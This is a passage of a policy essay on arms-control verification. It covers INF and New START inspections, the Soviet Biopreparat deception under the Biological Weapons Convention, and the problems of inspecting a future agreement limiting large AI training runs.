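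Negotiators settled inspection issues last, as one of them recalls in ADST's *The INF Treaty* (2016). Soviet officials first wanted inspectors only to count the missiles they were shown. They eventually agreed that inspectors at a declared site could look in any structure or container large enough to hide a banned missile, stage or launcher. They also accepted short notice, after arguing that the host needed time to prepare.

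Reagan and Gorbachev signed the INF Treaty on 8 December 1987. For the first three years each country could make 20 short-notice inspections a year, and both used all 60. The host had nine hours to bring a team of up to ten people to the site. Belgium, Britain, Italy, the Netherlands and West Germany also admitted Soviet inspectors to American bases on their territory. By 1991 the two countries had destroyed 2,692 missiles, 1,846 of them Soviet, according to Brookings (2016).

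### Twenty centimetres at Votkinsk

In October 1987, weeks before the INF Treaty was signed, Soviet officials disclosed that they were still building the SS-25, a long-range missile that the treaty allowed, and that its first stage looked like that of the banned SS-20. The factory at Votkinsk, near the Ural Mountains, had assembled both. American inspectors could have told them apart by opening every missile, but this would have revealed far more about the SS-25 than Moscow would accept, and Washington would not have accepted such inspections at its own plants.

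Soviet negotiators suggested permanent monitoring at the factory gate, which the United States had proposed earlier but had come to think unnecessary. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *INF Continuous Portal Monitoring Inspections*, up to 30 Americans could live beside the plant, watch its gates day and night and patrol its perimeter for up to 13 years, but they could not enter. The first 24 arrived in July 1988 in what was then a closed city of 100,000 people.

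In return, Soviet inspectors watched a rocket-motor plant at Magna, Utah. They inspected any vehicle carrying either a missile stage or cargo longer than 3.68 metres and wider than 1.02 metres. The American government built them an apartment complex with a swimming pool and tennis court.

American inspectors at Votkinsk could tell an SS-20 from an SS-25 by the length of its second stage, which was 2.87 metres on the SS-20 and 3.07 metres on the SS-25. An X-ray machine called CargoScan measured the stage through the closed canister while a cable pulled the railcar past. The inspectors only had to detect a 20-centimetre difference, so they did not need to see how the rest of the missile worked.

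Inspectors could also have eight canisters a year opened, but that alone would have been a weak check. If 80 missiles left the factory in a year and four were disguised SS-20s, opening eight at random would have a 35 per cent chance of finding at least one. A scanner that measured every missile could catch all four.

The scanner was not ready until January 1990, and Soviet officials then raised objections about its safety, its operating procedures and the storage of its magnetic tapes. In March they moved three missiles out of the American compound without letting inspectors scan them, as the Federation of American Scientists recounts. The inspectors had one canister opened instead, and Secretary of State James Baker protested to Moscow. Experts from both sides spent five days at the factory and agreed on changes to the procedures, and scanning began by the end of the month. Soviet officials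 later complained that the images were several centimetres larger than the rules allowed. They had accepted the scanner in principle but still worried about how much it recorded.

Once the missiles were at their bases, inspectors instead measured neutrons outside the canister. The pattern differed between the two missiles because an SS-25 carried one warhead and an SS-20 three. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *Inspections with Radiation Detection Equipment*, the Americans first measured examples of both missiles and then compared later readings with those. If a reading differed by more than 50 per cent, the host had to open the canister. Inspectors could also pick one canister to open at random, whatever the readings.

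Neither method would have found an SS-20 assembled at a secret factory, and the United States had given up the right to search for one. Inspectors thoroughly checked what they could for 13 years. Monitoring under the INF Treaty ended on 31 May 2001, according to the US Defense Threat Reduction Agency (DTRA). Russia later deployed a missile that the treaty banned, and the United States withdrew in August 2019. The timing suggests that inspections may have discouraged cheating, but Perkovich suggests another possible reason for the violation, which is that Russia had come to see the treaty as unfair as the military balance changed.

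### From 28 inspections to 18

START I, signed in 1991, extended inspection to the long-range missiles, submarines and bombers at the centre of both countries' nuclear forces. New START replaced it in 2011. The table draws on the Union of Concerned Scientists' *Verification of New START* (2010), which supports the treaty, and the Heritage Foundation's *New START* (2010), which opposes it.

| | START I | New START |
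| --- | --- | --- |
| Warhead limit | 6,000, by counting rules | 1,550 deployed, with each bomber counted as one |
| Short-notice inspections a year | 28 | 18 |
| Sites open to American inspectors | About 70 | 35 |
| Warheads on a missile | The number attributed to its type | The number it actually carries |
| Flight-test data | From every test, with a few exceptions | From at most five tests a year |
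| Votkinsk factory | Permanent monitoring | 48 hours' notice before a missile leaves |
| Time to bring inspectors to a site | Nine hours | 24 hours |

START I had about a dozen kinds of inspection and exhibition, including visits to places suspected of secretly assembling mobile missiles. New START had two kinds of inspection. Each year, each country could make ten Type One inspections at bases with deployed missiles, submarines or bombers, and eight Type Two inspections at places that held only undeployed weapons. A Type One visit combined two START I inspections, one to check the declared numbers at a base and one to check the warheads on a missile.

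Flight-test data mattered more under START I because the treaty counted every missile of a type as carrying the largest number of warheads released in tests, even if most carried fewer. The data, which a missile radios to the ground during a test, include signs of how many warheads it releases. In July 2009 the counting rule produced a total of more than 5,900 deployed US warheads, while the Pentagon put the real number below 2,200.

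New START also gave every missile and heavy bomber its own permanent identifier. The *Annex on Inspection Activities* required the owner to mark a missile's first stage and repeat the mark on its canister. Each country told the other when it moved a missile, so inspectors at a base could check the marks they saw against an up-to-date list. The owner would need to explain any missile whose mark was unlisted or listed elsewhere.

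The Heritage Foundation's group argued that inspection should have become stricter, because cheating matters more as arsenals shrink. The total number of visits fell instead, though visits per Russian site rose slightly, from 0.4 to 0.5 a year. The count of actual warheads was clearly more intrusive. Monitoring of new mobile missiles was clearly weaker after the Bush administration agreed to end permanent monitoring at Votkinsk and Russia refused to bring it back.

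### Counting the warheads on one missile

A Type One inspection of a land-based missile went roughly as follows.

1. The team lands at an agreed airport, and within four hours its leader names the base and the type of inspection.
2. The host restricts movement at the base and brings the team there within 24 hours.
3. The host states how many warheads each deployed missile at the base carries, and the inspectors choose a missile.
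4. The inspectors read the missile's identifier. The crew then prepares the front section, which holds the warheads, for viewing.
5. The crew covers the warheads, and the inspectors count the objects under the covers.
6. If the host says that one of the objects is not a nuclear warhead, the inspectors may check it with a neutron detector.

Suppose the host has declared three warheads and the inspectors see four objects. The host says the fourth is a decoy. If the detector picks up no more neutrons from it than the natural background, the count remains three.

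The host could cheat by removing a warhead before the inspectors saw the front section. START I therefore let them watch the upper edge of the silo or launch tube continuously, as the State Department's *Annex 3 to the Inspection Protocol* sets out. The inspectors also needed to see the objects clearly, so the State Department's *Cable 09STATE95978* (2009), an American negotiating draft, proposed a viewing point no more than five metres away.

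The covers hide the shape of the warheads but leave their number visible, though a large cover can hide the number too. In 2005 the State Department reported that some Russian covers were too big for inspectors to confirm the count. The US Department of Defense describes extra measurements and seals that the two countries worked out for the SS-25 to show that the cover was fitted as agreed. The Heritage Foundation's group complained that New START set no general limit on the size of covers.

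The group also pointed out a weakness in the detector, which descends from the one that Sandia Lab News says American engineers designed for the INF Treaty. Plutonium gives off neutrons steadily, but highly enriched uranium gives off very few, so a warhead without plutonium might pass as a decoy. This would matter only if inspectors happened to choose a missile carrying such a warhead.

### Warheads in storage

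The missile treaties never gave inspectors a way to count warheads in storage. Even the INF Treaty, which required missiles to be destroyed, let their owner first remove and keep the nuclear device and the guidance system. The Soviet side wanted the American warheads destroyed too, but the United States objected, partly because this would be hard to verify. According to *Radiation detection in treaty verification*, the neutron measurements at missile bases were the only INF inspections that concerned nuclear components.

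New START limited each country to 1,550 deployed warheads, but Perkovich puts each country's stock of strategic warheads at roughly 4,000, so more than half of each stock was outside the limit. UNIDIR's 2023 trial used some New START procedures, but only for the much easier job of confirming that a site was empty.

Hiding warheads in storage did not violate the missile treaties, so the treaties do not show that either country would have opened its warhead stores if doing so had been a way to catch violations. This makes them weaker evidence against the low-stakes view.

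### How much a hidden missile would have mattered

The low-stakes view is also consistent with the inspections that did take place. Deployed missiles were vital to both countries, but on this view a few undetected extra missiles might have mattered very little, because each side had a large force that could survive an attack.

Invented numbers for New START show how this works. Suppose Russia has 400 deployed missiles and inspectors choose ten at random each year.

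| Missiles with two extra warheads | Total excess | Chance of finding one in a year |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 8 | 16 warheads, or 1 per cent of the limit | 18 per cent |
| 40 | 80 warheads, or 5 per cent of the limit | 65 per cent |

The smaller excess would probably go undetected for a year, but neither excess would let Russia find and destroy American submarines at sea. Those submarines could still retaliate, so the extra warheads would not make a first strike much safer for Russia.

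Mobile missiles are the main difficulty for this argument, because inspectors can sample only missiles they know about. START I confined mobile launchers at their bases to areas of no more than five square kilometres, with at most ten launchers in each. Russia broke the rule by keeping SS-25 launchers outside these areas for long periods. It eventually admitted inspectors to the site, but the Heritage Foundation's group saw the episode as proof that Russia could operate mobile missiles from unusual sites. New START dropped the limits on area, and the group feared that Russia could hide an entire force.

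A country might also prepare to expand quickly without breaking the treaty. Russia had declared that its Bulava submarine missile could carry six warheads, but Russian sources later claimed it could carry ten. A country with such missiles could store extra warheads, then leave the treaty and load them. The United States had the same option, since spare room on its missiles accounted for part of the gap between its 5,900 counted warheads and its real total. Inspectors might notice the loading once it began, but they could not stop it.

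These objections show that New START could miss a serious violation more easily than its supporters suggested. They are weaker evidence that such a violation would have been decisive. Hidden mobile missiles could threaten silos and air bases, but submarines would be just as hard to find.

The Reagan administration had publicly insisted that even minor treaty violations mattered. Yet in the INF negotiations it gave up suspect-site inspections, in practice accepting some risk of hidden SS-20s to keep Soviet inspectors out of American plants. The missile treaties disprove the claim that rivals never open forces central to their security to inspection, but they do not rule out the narrower claim that rivals do so only when they could survive being cheated.

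### The end of New START inspections

The inspections continued at first despite bad relations. In November 2019, three months after the INF Treaty ended, Russia said it had shown an American team its new Avangard hypersonic missile, as Trevithick (2019) reported in *U.S. Inspectors Have Examined Russia's Imminently Operational Hypersonic Missile*. The two countries agreed to suspend inspections in 2020 because of the COVID-19 pandemic, and in February 2021 they extended New START for five years.

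Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022. NTI records that the United States tried to restart inspections in the second half of that year and that Russia refused. Russian officials argued that inspections had become one-sided. According to TASS, the Russian state news agency, flight bans and problems with visas and payments kept Russian inspectors out of the United States. On 21 February 2023 President Putin suspended the treaty, citing American support for Ukraine. Russia said it would still respect the numerical limits, and in June the two governments agreed to keep exchanging notifications.

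In September 2025, Putin offered to observe the treaty's limits for a year after it expired, but without verification. President Trump said this "sounds like a good idea to me", according to the Federation of American Scientists' *The Aftermath*, but the United States never formally replied. The treaty expired on 5 February 2026. Trump called for a new one, and US official Thomas DiNanno told a disarmament conference that a treaty "with only one nuclear power is simply inappropriate", in remarks reported by RFE/RL.

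Six days after New START expired, Wolf (2026) reported in *Russia agrees to abide by expired New START nuclear arms limits* that Russia would keep to the treaty's limits as long as the United States did. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Nukes Without Limits* mentions reports that the two governments had agreed to keep talking and work on a successor. But in March, Liang (2026) wrote in *New START Expires As U.S. Urges 'Modernized' Treaty* that the two countries had no legally binding limits on their strategic weapons.

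There is little sign that Russia stopped inspections because cheating had become more tempting. According to an assessment quoted by the Federation of American Scientists, Russia may have exceeded the warhead limit by a small number during parts of 2024, but this was more than a year after the suspension. A few extra long-range warheads would also hardly have helped Russia in Ukraine.

Russia may have become more concerned about what inspections would disclose. Ukrainian drones struck a Russian strategic bomber base in December 2022, and when Putin suspended the treaty he accused the West of helping with such attacks. A government in that position has good reason to keep American officers away from its bases. But Russia had refused inspections before the attack, so the attack cannot explain the original refusal.

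The collapse in relations explains the timing better, but it does not fully explain why Russia stopped inspections while keeping the limits and notifications. Washington wanted inspections, and Russia could withhold them without starting an arms race it might struggle to afford. Putin's reference to Ukraine, a dispute that better inspection procedures could not settle, also suggests that he was using access as a bargaining tool. Iran had done much the same in 2021, when it cut inspectors' access after losing sanctions relief.

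New START's expiry in 2026 is weaker evidence about tolerance for inspection, because the American objection was that the treaty covered only Russia. The expiry also had little practical effect on verification, since inspectors had not visited for nearly six years. Satellites can still be used to count silos and submarines, but not the warheads on each missile.

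## The biological weapons ban and the Soviet Biopreparat programme

When American inspectors moved in beside the Votkinsk missile factory in 1988, the Soviet Union was running a large biological weapons programme that the inspectors had no right to look for. The programme violated the Biological Weapons Convention of 1972, which bans the development, production and stockpiling of these weapons but has no inspectors. Governments left inspection out partly because they thought cheating would matter little.

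### Why nobody insisted on inspectors

In November 1969 President Nixon announced that the United States would give up biological weapons and destroy its stocks, whatever other countries did. Britain had proposed a treaty banning the weapons a few months earlier. The Soviet Union wanted a single treaty that also covered chemical weapons, but on 30 March 1971 it submitted a draft on biological weapons alone. *Memorandum From Michael Guhin of the National Security Council Staff*, sent to Henry Kissinger the same day, said the Soviet draft looked very similar to the British one.

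According to Leitenberg's *Biological Weapons Arms Control* (1996), the Soviet Union would not consider on-site verification until 1986 and 1987. American and Soviet negotiators settled the treaty's final text between them. They removed both the ban on research and the verification provisions in the British draft, according to Leitenberg's later slides for CISSM, a research centre at the University of Maryland.

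The United States was willing to sign the ban without inspections. Fred Iklé, the head of the US arms control agency, explained why to the Senate in his 1974 *Statement by the Director of the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency*. He admitted that the ban was difficult to verify in closed societies. But he called the weapons' military utility "dubious at best", because their effects were unpredictable and nobody had military experience with them. The United States was therefore not giving up a useful weapon, and verification was "less important". He added that the convention should not become a precedent for other treaties. At a later House of Representatives hearing, the subcommittee chairman, Christopher Shays, likewise said the ban lacked verification because governments had not considered biological weapons militarily significant.

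Iklé's argument was reasonable but incomplete. The United States had already destroyed its weapons, so without a treaty it would have had none while the Soviet Union remained free to build them. But the argument mainly concerned what the United States was giving up, and Soviet officials might still have seen more value in the weapons than American officials did.

Some people had also warned that the weapons could become much more dangerous. In 1970 several non-aligned countries argued that biological weapons were a minor military threat and that negotiators should concentrate on chemical ones. *Possible Comments on BW* (1970), a note of suggested replies for a scientific expert, countered that further development could endanger the future of human life, and pointed to recent advances in molecular genetics. The next year, according to Leitenberg's slides, four Soviet scientists told the Communist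 Party's Central Committee that the field could produce weapons that older methods could not. Their main motive was to get money for genetics research.

Given this history, the convention's low verification score is weaker evidence than it appears against the view that higher stakes bring stricter inspection. People now regard biological weapons as extremely dangerous, but the governments that wrote the treaty mostly did not think them very useful in war. They underestimated the weapons and so demanded little verification, as the view would predict. A member that suspected cheating could complain to the UN Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto.

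### The organisation behind the civilian cover

The Soviet Union ratified the convention in 1975 and declared that it had no biological weapons. It had worked on them since 1928, and Leitenberg finds that after 1972 it created most of the institutes whose work violated the convention.

Many of these institutes belonged to Biopreparat, set up in 1973. According to David Kelly, a British microbiologist who later inspected several of its sites, it gave the weapons work a civilian cover. In *The Trilateral Agreement*, Kelly (2002) places Biopreparat at the edge of the programme, supplying expertise and technology to the military. The defence ministry had its own laboratories at Kirov, Zagorsk and Sverdlovsk, and the agriculture ministry worked on weapons against crops and livestock.

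Leitenberg's slides list five main Biopreparat sites and 40 other facilities, including plants that would start production if war came. Kanatjan Alibekov, a deputy director who later took the name Ken Alibek, put Biopreparat's staff at more than 30,000 and the staff of the whole Soviet programme at about 60,000. These totals depend on who is counted. At Vector, the institute at Koltsovo in Siberia, only 30 of the 4,200 staff were cleared to know that the work was for offensive weapons.

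CISSM's slides describe several layers of cover story. Local people were told that an institute did civilian research, which was true of about 15 per cent of its work. Some of the staff were told that the secret part was defence against foreign biological weapons. Scientists at the military laboratories knew about the convention, but officials told them that the Americans were breaking it. Biopreparat scientists later claimed that nobody had told them about the convention. *Pravda* reported that the convention had taken effect but did not print the articles that set out the ban.

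The United States had encouraged the Soviet belief that the Americans were cheating. Until mid-1971, American agencies fed Soviet intelligence false information, including a claim that Washington had kept a covert offensive programme after Nixon's announcement. Leitenberg found no mention of this disinformation in the available Politburo papers, so it may not have influenced the decision to expand the Soviet programme.

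In April 1979 anthrax spores escaped from the military site at Sverdlovsk, now Yekaterinburg. At least 66 people died, according to a study by Matthew Meselson and colleagues published in *Science* in 1994. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. The Carter and Reagan administrations protested six or seven times, and the Soviet foreign ministry accused them of harming the convention and destroying détente. Meselson's team was able to visit the city in 1992 and found that most of the victims had been in a narrow zone downwind of the site on the same day.

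From 1984, the US government used its annual reports to accuse the Soviet Union of violating the convention. The Defense Intelligence Agency argued that the Soviet effort was too large for any peaceful or protective purpose. But the evidence that persuaded American and British leaders to act came from Vladimir Pasechnik, the director of Biopreparat's institute in Leningrad, who defected to Britain in October 1989.

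Britain and the United States confronted Moscow in May 1990 and kept the matter quiet, partly to avoid weakening Gorbachev. When Alibek brought a draft denial to the foreign ministry, Deputy Foreign Minister Viktor Karpov told him, "I know that none of what is written here is true." Gorbachev also denied the programme but invited experts from both countries to visit Biopreparat.

### What the visitors saw

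| Date | Host | Sites |
| --- | --- | --- |
| January 1991 | Soviet Union | Biopreparat institutes at Chekhov, Obolensk, Koltsovo and Leningrad |
| December 1991 | United States | Dugway, Fort Detrick, Pine Bluff and a vaccine contractor in Pennsylvania |
| October 1993 | Russia | Pokrov and Berdsk |
| January 1994 | Russia | Omutninsk and, for the second time, Obolensk |
| February 1994 | United States | Two Pfizer sites and the Plum Island animal disease laboratory |
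| March 1994 | Britain | Evans Medical in Liverpool |

Before the first visits, the two sides negotiated the sites, the length of each visit, and the team's size and vaccinations. Kelly, the only person to take part in all the visits, thought these talks gave the Soviet authorities time to clean up and prepare cover stories.

At Obolensk, the hosts kept the visitors out of some laboratories and test chambers, claiming the rooms were under quarantine. At Koltsovo, technical staff admitted researching smallpox, but senior officials then contradicted them. In Leningrad, where Pasechnik had worked, the hosts said test chambers were for agricultural projects. Alibek helped host the visits and confirmed the deception after he defected to the United States in 1992.

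Soviet officials demanded visits in return. Their team saw derelict equipment at the American sites, left over from the programme Nixon had ended, and claimed the United States was keeping it in reserve.

The Soviet Union dissolved that month. In January 1992 Russia's president, Boris Yeltsin, admitted "a lag in implementing" the convention, and in April he banned further work that violated it. Russia had a financial reason to cooperate, since the US Senate had made aid for destroying Russian strategic weapons conditional on a commitment to comply with arms control agreements. But new information from a defector suggested that the work was continuing. In September the United States, Britain and Russia signed a joint statement, known as the Trilateral Agreement, which opened non-military biological sites to visits at any time.

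The agreement allowed less access in practice. Each round of visits covered four sites, and Russia defined a site by its legal ownership, so visitors who wanted to look at a suspicious building next door had to give up one of their other visits. Rules to protect commercial secrets limited sampling and recording. Even so, the teams found large production plants in hardened buildings and space for lines that could fill weapons.

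That November, American and British observers also attended a Russian inquiry into the Leningrad institute. They asked all the questions while the Russian investigators watched. The inquiry concluded that nothing improper was going on, and the observers left deeply frustrated.

### Pfizer and Evans Medical

The Russian return visits in 1994 included sites owned by private companies. At a Pfizer site in Indiana, where the American government had built a biological weapons plant during the Second World War, the visitors found dilapidated equipment from the 1940s. They also went to Pfizer's plant at Groton, Connecticut. The company was so worried about its trade secrets that Vice-President Al Gore had to intervene before it would admit them.

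Kelly thought the visits were uncomfortable but unlikely to have harmed Pfizer's business. They still alarmed the American pharmaceutical industry, and Kelly believes the industry's reaction contributed to the United States rejecting an inspection protocol in 2001.

The visit to Evans Medical went more smoothly. Russia suspected the company of making anthrax, though it had only packaged anthrax vaccine for British troops in the 1991 Gulf War. Officials from the Foreign Office and the Ministry of Defence helped it prepare, and it gave the visitors enough access to show that the suspicion was false. Britain's trial inspections for the chemical weapons treaty had also suggested that this was possible. But one successful visit is little evidence that other companies would have accepted regular visits.

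### The military laboratories stay closed

The visits to Biopreparat could not show what the defence ministry was doing, so American and British officials wanted to see the military laboratories. This demand soon dominated the talks.

Russian negotiators set conditions rather than refusing outright. They insisted on first agreeing rules, definitions and lists of sites, and asked for access to American military medical laboratories overseas. In London in April 1994 the United States and Britain gave a confidential account of their own former weapons programmes. Russia did not reciprocate, and the presentation it gave in October fell well short of what they expected. According to Leitenberg, Russia agreed in principle in May 1995 to admit visitors to military sites that August, but by May 1996 nobody had been allowed in. The Russian foreign minister wrote to the American secretary of state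 in April 1996 and received no reply.

Russia's need to hide past violations explains its conduct at least as well as the low-stakes view, which is that it wanted to keep the weapons. American officials did say in 1994 that they had evidence of a continuing offensive programme. But Moscow had already opened missile bases that mattered more to its security than any biological weapon. It had declared those missiles to the other side, whereas it had spent almost twenty years denying that the biological programme existed. After 1991, Iraq had a similar need to hide past violations.

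Disagreement within the Russian government also mattered. According to Leitenberg's slides, Yeltsin complained that his deputies could not get straight answers and that he could not find out what was happening. The slides also describe how the defence ministry and military-industrial officials reversed concessions that Russian diplomats had made. The head of the commission that Yeltsin appointed to end the programme had been a deputy head of the Soviet chemical forces. Ordinary military secrecy may also have contributed, but it does not explain why Russia would not give a full confidential account of its past programme.

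Kelly considered the trilateral process a significant achievement. The visits confirmed much of what Pasechnik had said, produced evidence of violations between 1975 and 1991, and encouraged Yeltsin's admission. They also led Russia to dismantle some equipment at Obolensk. But the teams never found conclusive proof and could not establish whether Russia had stopped. Kelly blamed Russia's refusal to give a full account and open the military sites, but he also thought the agreement had been too ambitious. He regretted that the United States and Britain had accepted reciprocal visits, which let Russia change the subject to supposed Western violations.

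Kelly's view of managed access was gloomier than the results of the British trials. He thought it worked only with a high level of cooperation, because visitors naturally became suspicious of whatever their hosts covered up.

### Would inspectors have caught it?

Moscow would probably have refused to sign a treaty with inspections in 1972, so the realistic alternative to a treaty without them was no treaty. The Soviet programme would then have been legal, but Western governments might have been less inclined to assume that the threat had gone.

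Even if the Soviet Union had accepted inspectors, they would have had trouble finding the programme. The visitors in 1991 knew from Pasechnik which institutes to see and still found no conclusive proof. Inspectors in 1976 would have had to choose among many laboratories and factories with legitimate reasons to handle microbes. Vaynman and Volpe place biotechnology in their "dead zone" partly because military and civilian work look so similar.

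Some invented numbers show how much the success of inspections would depend on recognising a violation. If 45 of 500 plausible sites were breaking the treaty, inspectors who chose ten at random each year would have about a 61 per cent chance of visiting at least one guilty site in the first year. If they recognised a violation on only one in ten visits to guilty sites, their chance of catching one would be about 9 per cent a year, and about 80 per cent over the 18 years for which Leitenberg says the Soviet Union cheated successfully. The 80 per cent figure is probably too high, because a cover story that worked at one site would often work at the others. It also assumes that inspectors could visit military laboratories.

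The best opportunity would have come after the deaths at Sverdlovsk in 1979. Meselson's team traced the outbreak to the military site 13 years later, even though the KGB had confiscated hospital records. Investigators with a right to interview families and examine medical evidence at the time would probably have disproved the Soviet claim that contaminated meat was the cause. They might not have found the rest of the programme, but other governments would have had much stronger grounds to demand access. The Soviet Union could still have refused, as Syria later did under the chemical weapons treaty.

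Inspectors might also have changed Soviet behaviour without finding anything. Papers kept by the official Vitalii Kataev show that the Politburo discussed the programme in November 1986, when Soviet leaders expected the chemical weapons talks to lead to visits by foreign inspectors. The Politburo set a timetable for destroying the stockpiles and the lines that filled weapons. The military and Biopreparat won repeated delays, and advanced research continued. The prospect of inspection seems to have put pressure on the parts of the programme that would have been hardest to explain, without ending the programme.

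Iklé may have been right about the usefulness of the weapons. Leitenberg still doesn't know whom the Soviet military planned to use them against, or how, and he suspects that the programme may have been a case of weapons development running out of control. But a government can be tempted to build a weapon of doubtful military value if its officials believe in it, or if they want the budgets and laboratories. The Americans had judged the temptation partly by what the weapons were worth to the United States, so they accepted a treaty that provided no way to check whether the judgement was correct, and they had to wait for a defector to find out.

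### The protocol that Washington rejected

After Pasechnik's revelations and the discovery of Iraq's biological programme, more governments wanted to add verification to the convention. In 1993 GAO's *Arms Control*, a report by the US Congress's auditors, suggested that the visits to Russian, American and British sites might show how to overcome the obstacles to verification. A group of experts studied possible measures from 1991 to 1994, and negotiations on a protocol began in 1995. The draft would have required members to declare certain facilities, accept visits to them and allow investigations of suspected violations.

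The United States rejected the draft protocol in July 2001. According to SIPRI, its main objections were that the protocol would not be effective at catching violations and would let countries with secret programmes claim to be complying. It also argued that inspections would needlessly expose business secrets and information about national biodefence sites. Many governments had expected criticism, but Zanders, Hart and Kuhlau (2002), in *Chemical and biological weapon developments and arms control*, note that few had expected Washington to reject the whole negotiation as well as the text.

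Kelly's experience partly supports the first objection. He doubted that any procedure devised so far could establish whether Russia had permanently given up biological weapons. The worry about false reassurance is less convincing, since the visits to Biopreparat did not lead Washington or London to declare Russia innocent. Even severely restricted visits gave them more reasons for suspicion.

The disclosure objection was probably sincere, at least for companies. Biodefence secrets were harder to separate from questions about compliance. In September 2001 the New York Times reported on secret American biodefence research that came close to the treaty's limits. *Continued turbulence over BWC verification* (Rissanen 2002) cites diplomatic sources who said the United States had left this work out of its annual declarations to other members. The research may well have been legal, but inspectors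 could have asked awkward questions about it.

Washington offered weaker measures instead. Governments would clarify suspicions by mutual consent, and international teams could investigate unusual outbreaks and alleged attacks, but the investigated state would control the area. The measures would not cover suspicious laboratories. Rissanen considered this inadequate and argued that the American accusations against other countries strengthened the case for a verification system that could test them. Leitenberg also considers the rejection a serious loss, because he thinks the Soviet case shows that a state can cheat for years on a treaty that has no verification.

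The dispute almost wrecked the convention's review conference that December. Less than two hours before it was due to close, the American delegation proposed ending the negotiating group's mandate in exchange for annual meetings. Delegates from every region objected, and the conference adjourned for almost a year.

By then the United States had no biological arsenal to protect, yet it still opposed inspections, which counts against the low-stakes view. Concern about disclosure explains more of the decision, but the administration also rejected the negotiations themselves instead of only asking for safer inspection rules.

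### Talks in 2026

Members returned to the subject in December 2022, when their review conference set up a working group on strengthening the convention. The conference president, Leonardo Bencini, promised that no issue would be excluded, including verification and legally binding measures (quoted in Dando and Whitby, 2024).

In 2025 President Trump told the UN General Assembly that the United States would pioneer "an AI verification system that everyone can trust" for biological weapons. In CBW Events' *The Seventh Session of the BWC Working Group* (2025), the analyst Richard Guthrie asks whether such a system might leak secret information used to train it, and whether governments would trust conclusions they could not trace. In November 2025, China called for a legally binding protocol with an effective verification mechanism.

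The working group is attempting much less. Its draft report would create bodies to review scientific developments and promote cooperation, and an open-ended group to continue discussing compliance and verification. CBW Events' *The Ninth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026) reports that delegates had at least informally agreed 93.5 per cent of the text by the end of August. But the agreement is provisional, and any country can block the final report.

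Iran and Russia had objected in earlier sessions. In August the United States questioned references to legally binding verification, while India wanted any arrangements to treat all members equally. Russia also pressed for its proposal on overseas military laboratories, a subject it had used to delay the trilateral visits thirty years earlier.

The group's last session is scheduled for 7 to 11 December 2026 in Geneva, according to UNODA's *Biological Weapons Convention Working Group on the Strengthening of the Convention*, and the group must report to a review conference in 2027. Bencini warned in August that the process could collapse without an agreement. Even if members adopt the draft, it will not provide for inspections, and they will still have to decide whether any future verification measures should be binding.

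## What inspection of an AI agreement would expose

Daley places advanced computing somewhere between missile silos, which satellites can count, and biotechnology, which still has no standing inspection system. A large AI data centre is about as easy to find as a silo because it needs thousands of specialised chips and a great deal of electricity. But its work is as hard to judge as a biology laboratory's, since the same chips can answer customers' questions, analyse intelligence or train a new model.

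AI agreements could face a severe form of the verification paradox. A state that secretly built a much better AI system might gain a great deal, so other states would want close inspection. But this would expose some of the most valuable secrets that governments and companies have. However, some writers argue that a danger to everyone would justify letting inspectors in, and others argue that nuclear treaties have already overcome similar difficulties.

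### Declaring large training runs

Daley examines the problem through an imagined agreement between the United States and China covering training runs, the long calculations that turn data into a working AI model. Each country would declare in advance any run that uses more than a set amount of computation and accept monitoring of it. Undeclared runs above that threshold would be forbidden. Laboratories, cloud companies and owners of large groups of chips would keep records that are hard to falsify, and a joint secretariat would compare the records with lists of chips. If the secretariat found signs of a violation, it could ask for managed access to a site.

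This would be a shallow agreement in Downs and colleagues' sense, because neither country would have to stop or slow its work. Each would only get warning of the other's large projects. Daley thinks both might want that warning if they expect any lead to be temporary and a surprise would force them into an expensive rush to catch up. If a lead could become permanent, the country in front would have no reason to take part. The temptation to cheat therefore depends on how long a lead in AI lasts, which neither government can know in advance.

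### From chip counts to training code

Even this modest agreement would need detailed inspection. Suppose the threshold is 10²⁶ operations, and a data centre with 50,000 Nvidia H100 chips reports that it carried out no run of that size in the past 90 days. Each chip can perform about 10¹⁵ operations a second.

| What inspectors know | Most computation the site could have put into one run |
| --- | --- |
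| The number of chips | 3.9 × 10²⁶ |
| Also, that the chips worked at 40 per cent of capacity | 1.6 × 10²⁶ |
| Also, that only a quarter of this work was training | 0.4 × 10²⁶ |

To rule out a violation at a site, inspectors must find out what the chips were doing. In the process, they learn how much of the company's capacity serves customers and how much goes into new models. They must also examine the connections between data centres to check whether the site contributed to a larger training run spread over several of them.

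| What inspectors would examine | What it would help them check | What else it could reveal |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Number, type and location of chips | Whether a site could carry out a large run | How much computing power a state could turn to military work in a crisis |
| Connections between chips and between sites | Whether several groups of chips worked on one run | Bottlenecks, and which sites support military or intelligence work |
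| Chip use and network traffic | Whether activity matches the declarations | How often a laboratory runs experiments, and how reliable a country's data centres are |
| Training code and data | How large a run is and what it produces | The laboratory's methods, and any classified or private material in the data |
| Research staff | Whether anyone is working on a hidden project | Future plans, unannounced military work and the people a rival might want to recruit |

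*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), a much more restrictive draft treaty, shows how detailed such access might become. Within 120 days each country would hand over a register of its chips, with serial numbers where available, and update it at least every 90 days. It would also give 14 days' notice before moving any chips. Inspectors could read all the code and data for medium-sized training runs, but they could not take storage devices away.

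The reference agreement might manage with less detailed reports, but they would not remove the problem. Daley points out that a series of bare totals could reveal the timing of a laboratory's experiments. A rival could combine those totals with satellite images, power consumption, job advertisements and scientific papers to work out when a new model was due. It could also store the data and analyse them again years later with better AI, so a government would have to consider what future systems might infer from records that look harmless today.

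Military and intelligence data centres are the hardest places to inspect. Scher and colleagues would allow more automated monitoring and less physical access there, and they admit that unequal treatment could make the agreement look unfair. This arrangement would also leave the lightest inspection at the sites where a government could most easily hide a forbidden run. Inspectors faced the same difficulty at Iraq's palaces and Iran's military bases.

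### Fear, doubt and rising demands

Daley mainly argues that these problems make each other worse. A government that fears espionage limits the data it hands over. The other side then becomes less sure of compliance, and its legislators, generals and officials use that doubt to demand a higher standard of proof. Meeting it takes more intrusive monitoring, which revives the fear of espionage.

Better technology could speed up this cycle. Suppose a full set of records gives inspectors an 80 per cent chance of detecting a violation and exposes secrets worth 1.5 to the inspected state. The state accepts because the agreement is worth 2 to it. New analytical tools then raise the chance of detection to 90 per cent, but they also raise the value of what a rival can infer from the same records to 2.5. The state will now hand over at most 80 per cent of the records, which brings the exposure back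 down to 2. If the chance of detection falls in proportion, it drops to 72 per cent, which is lower than before the new tools.

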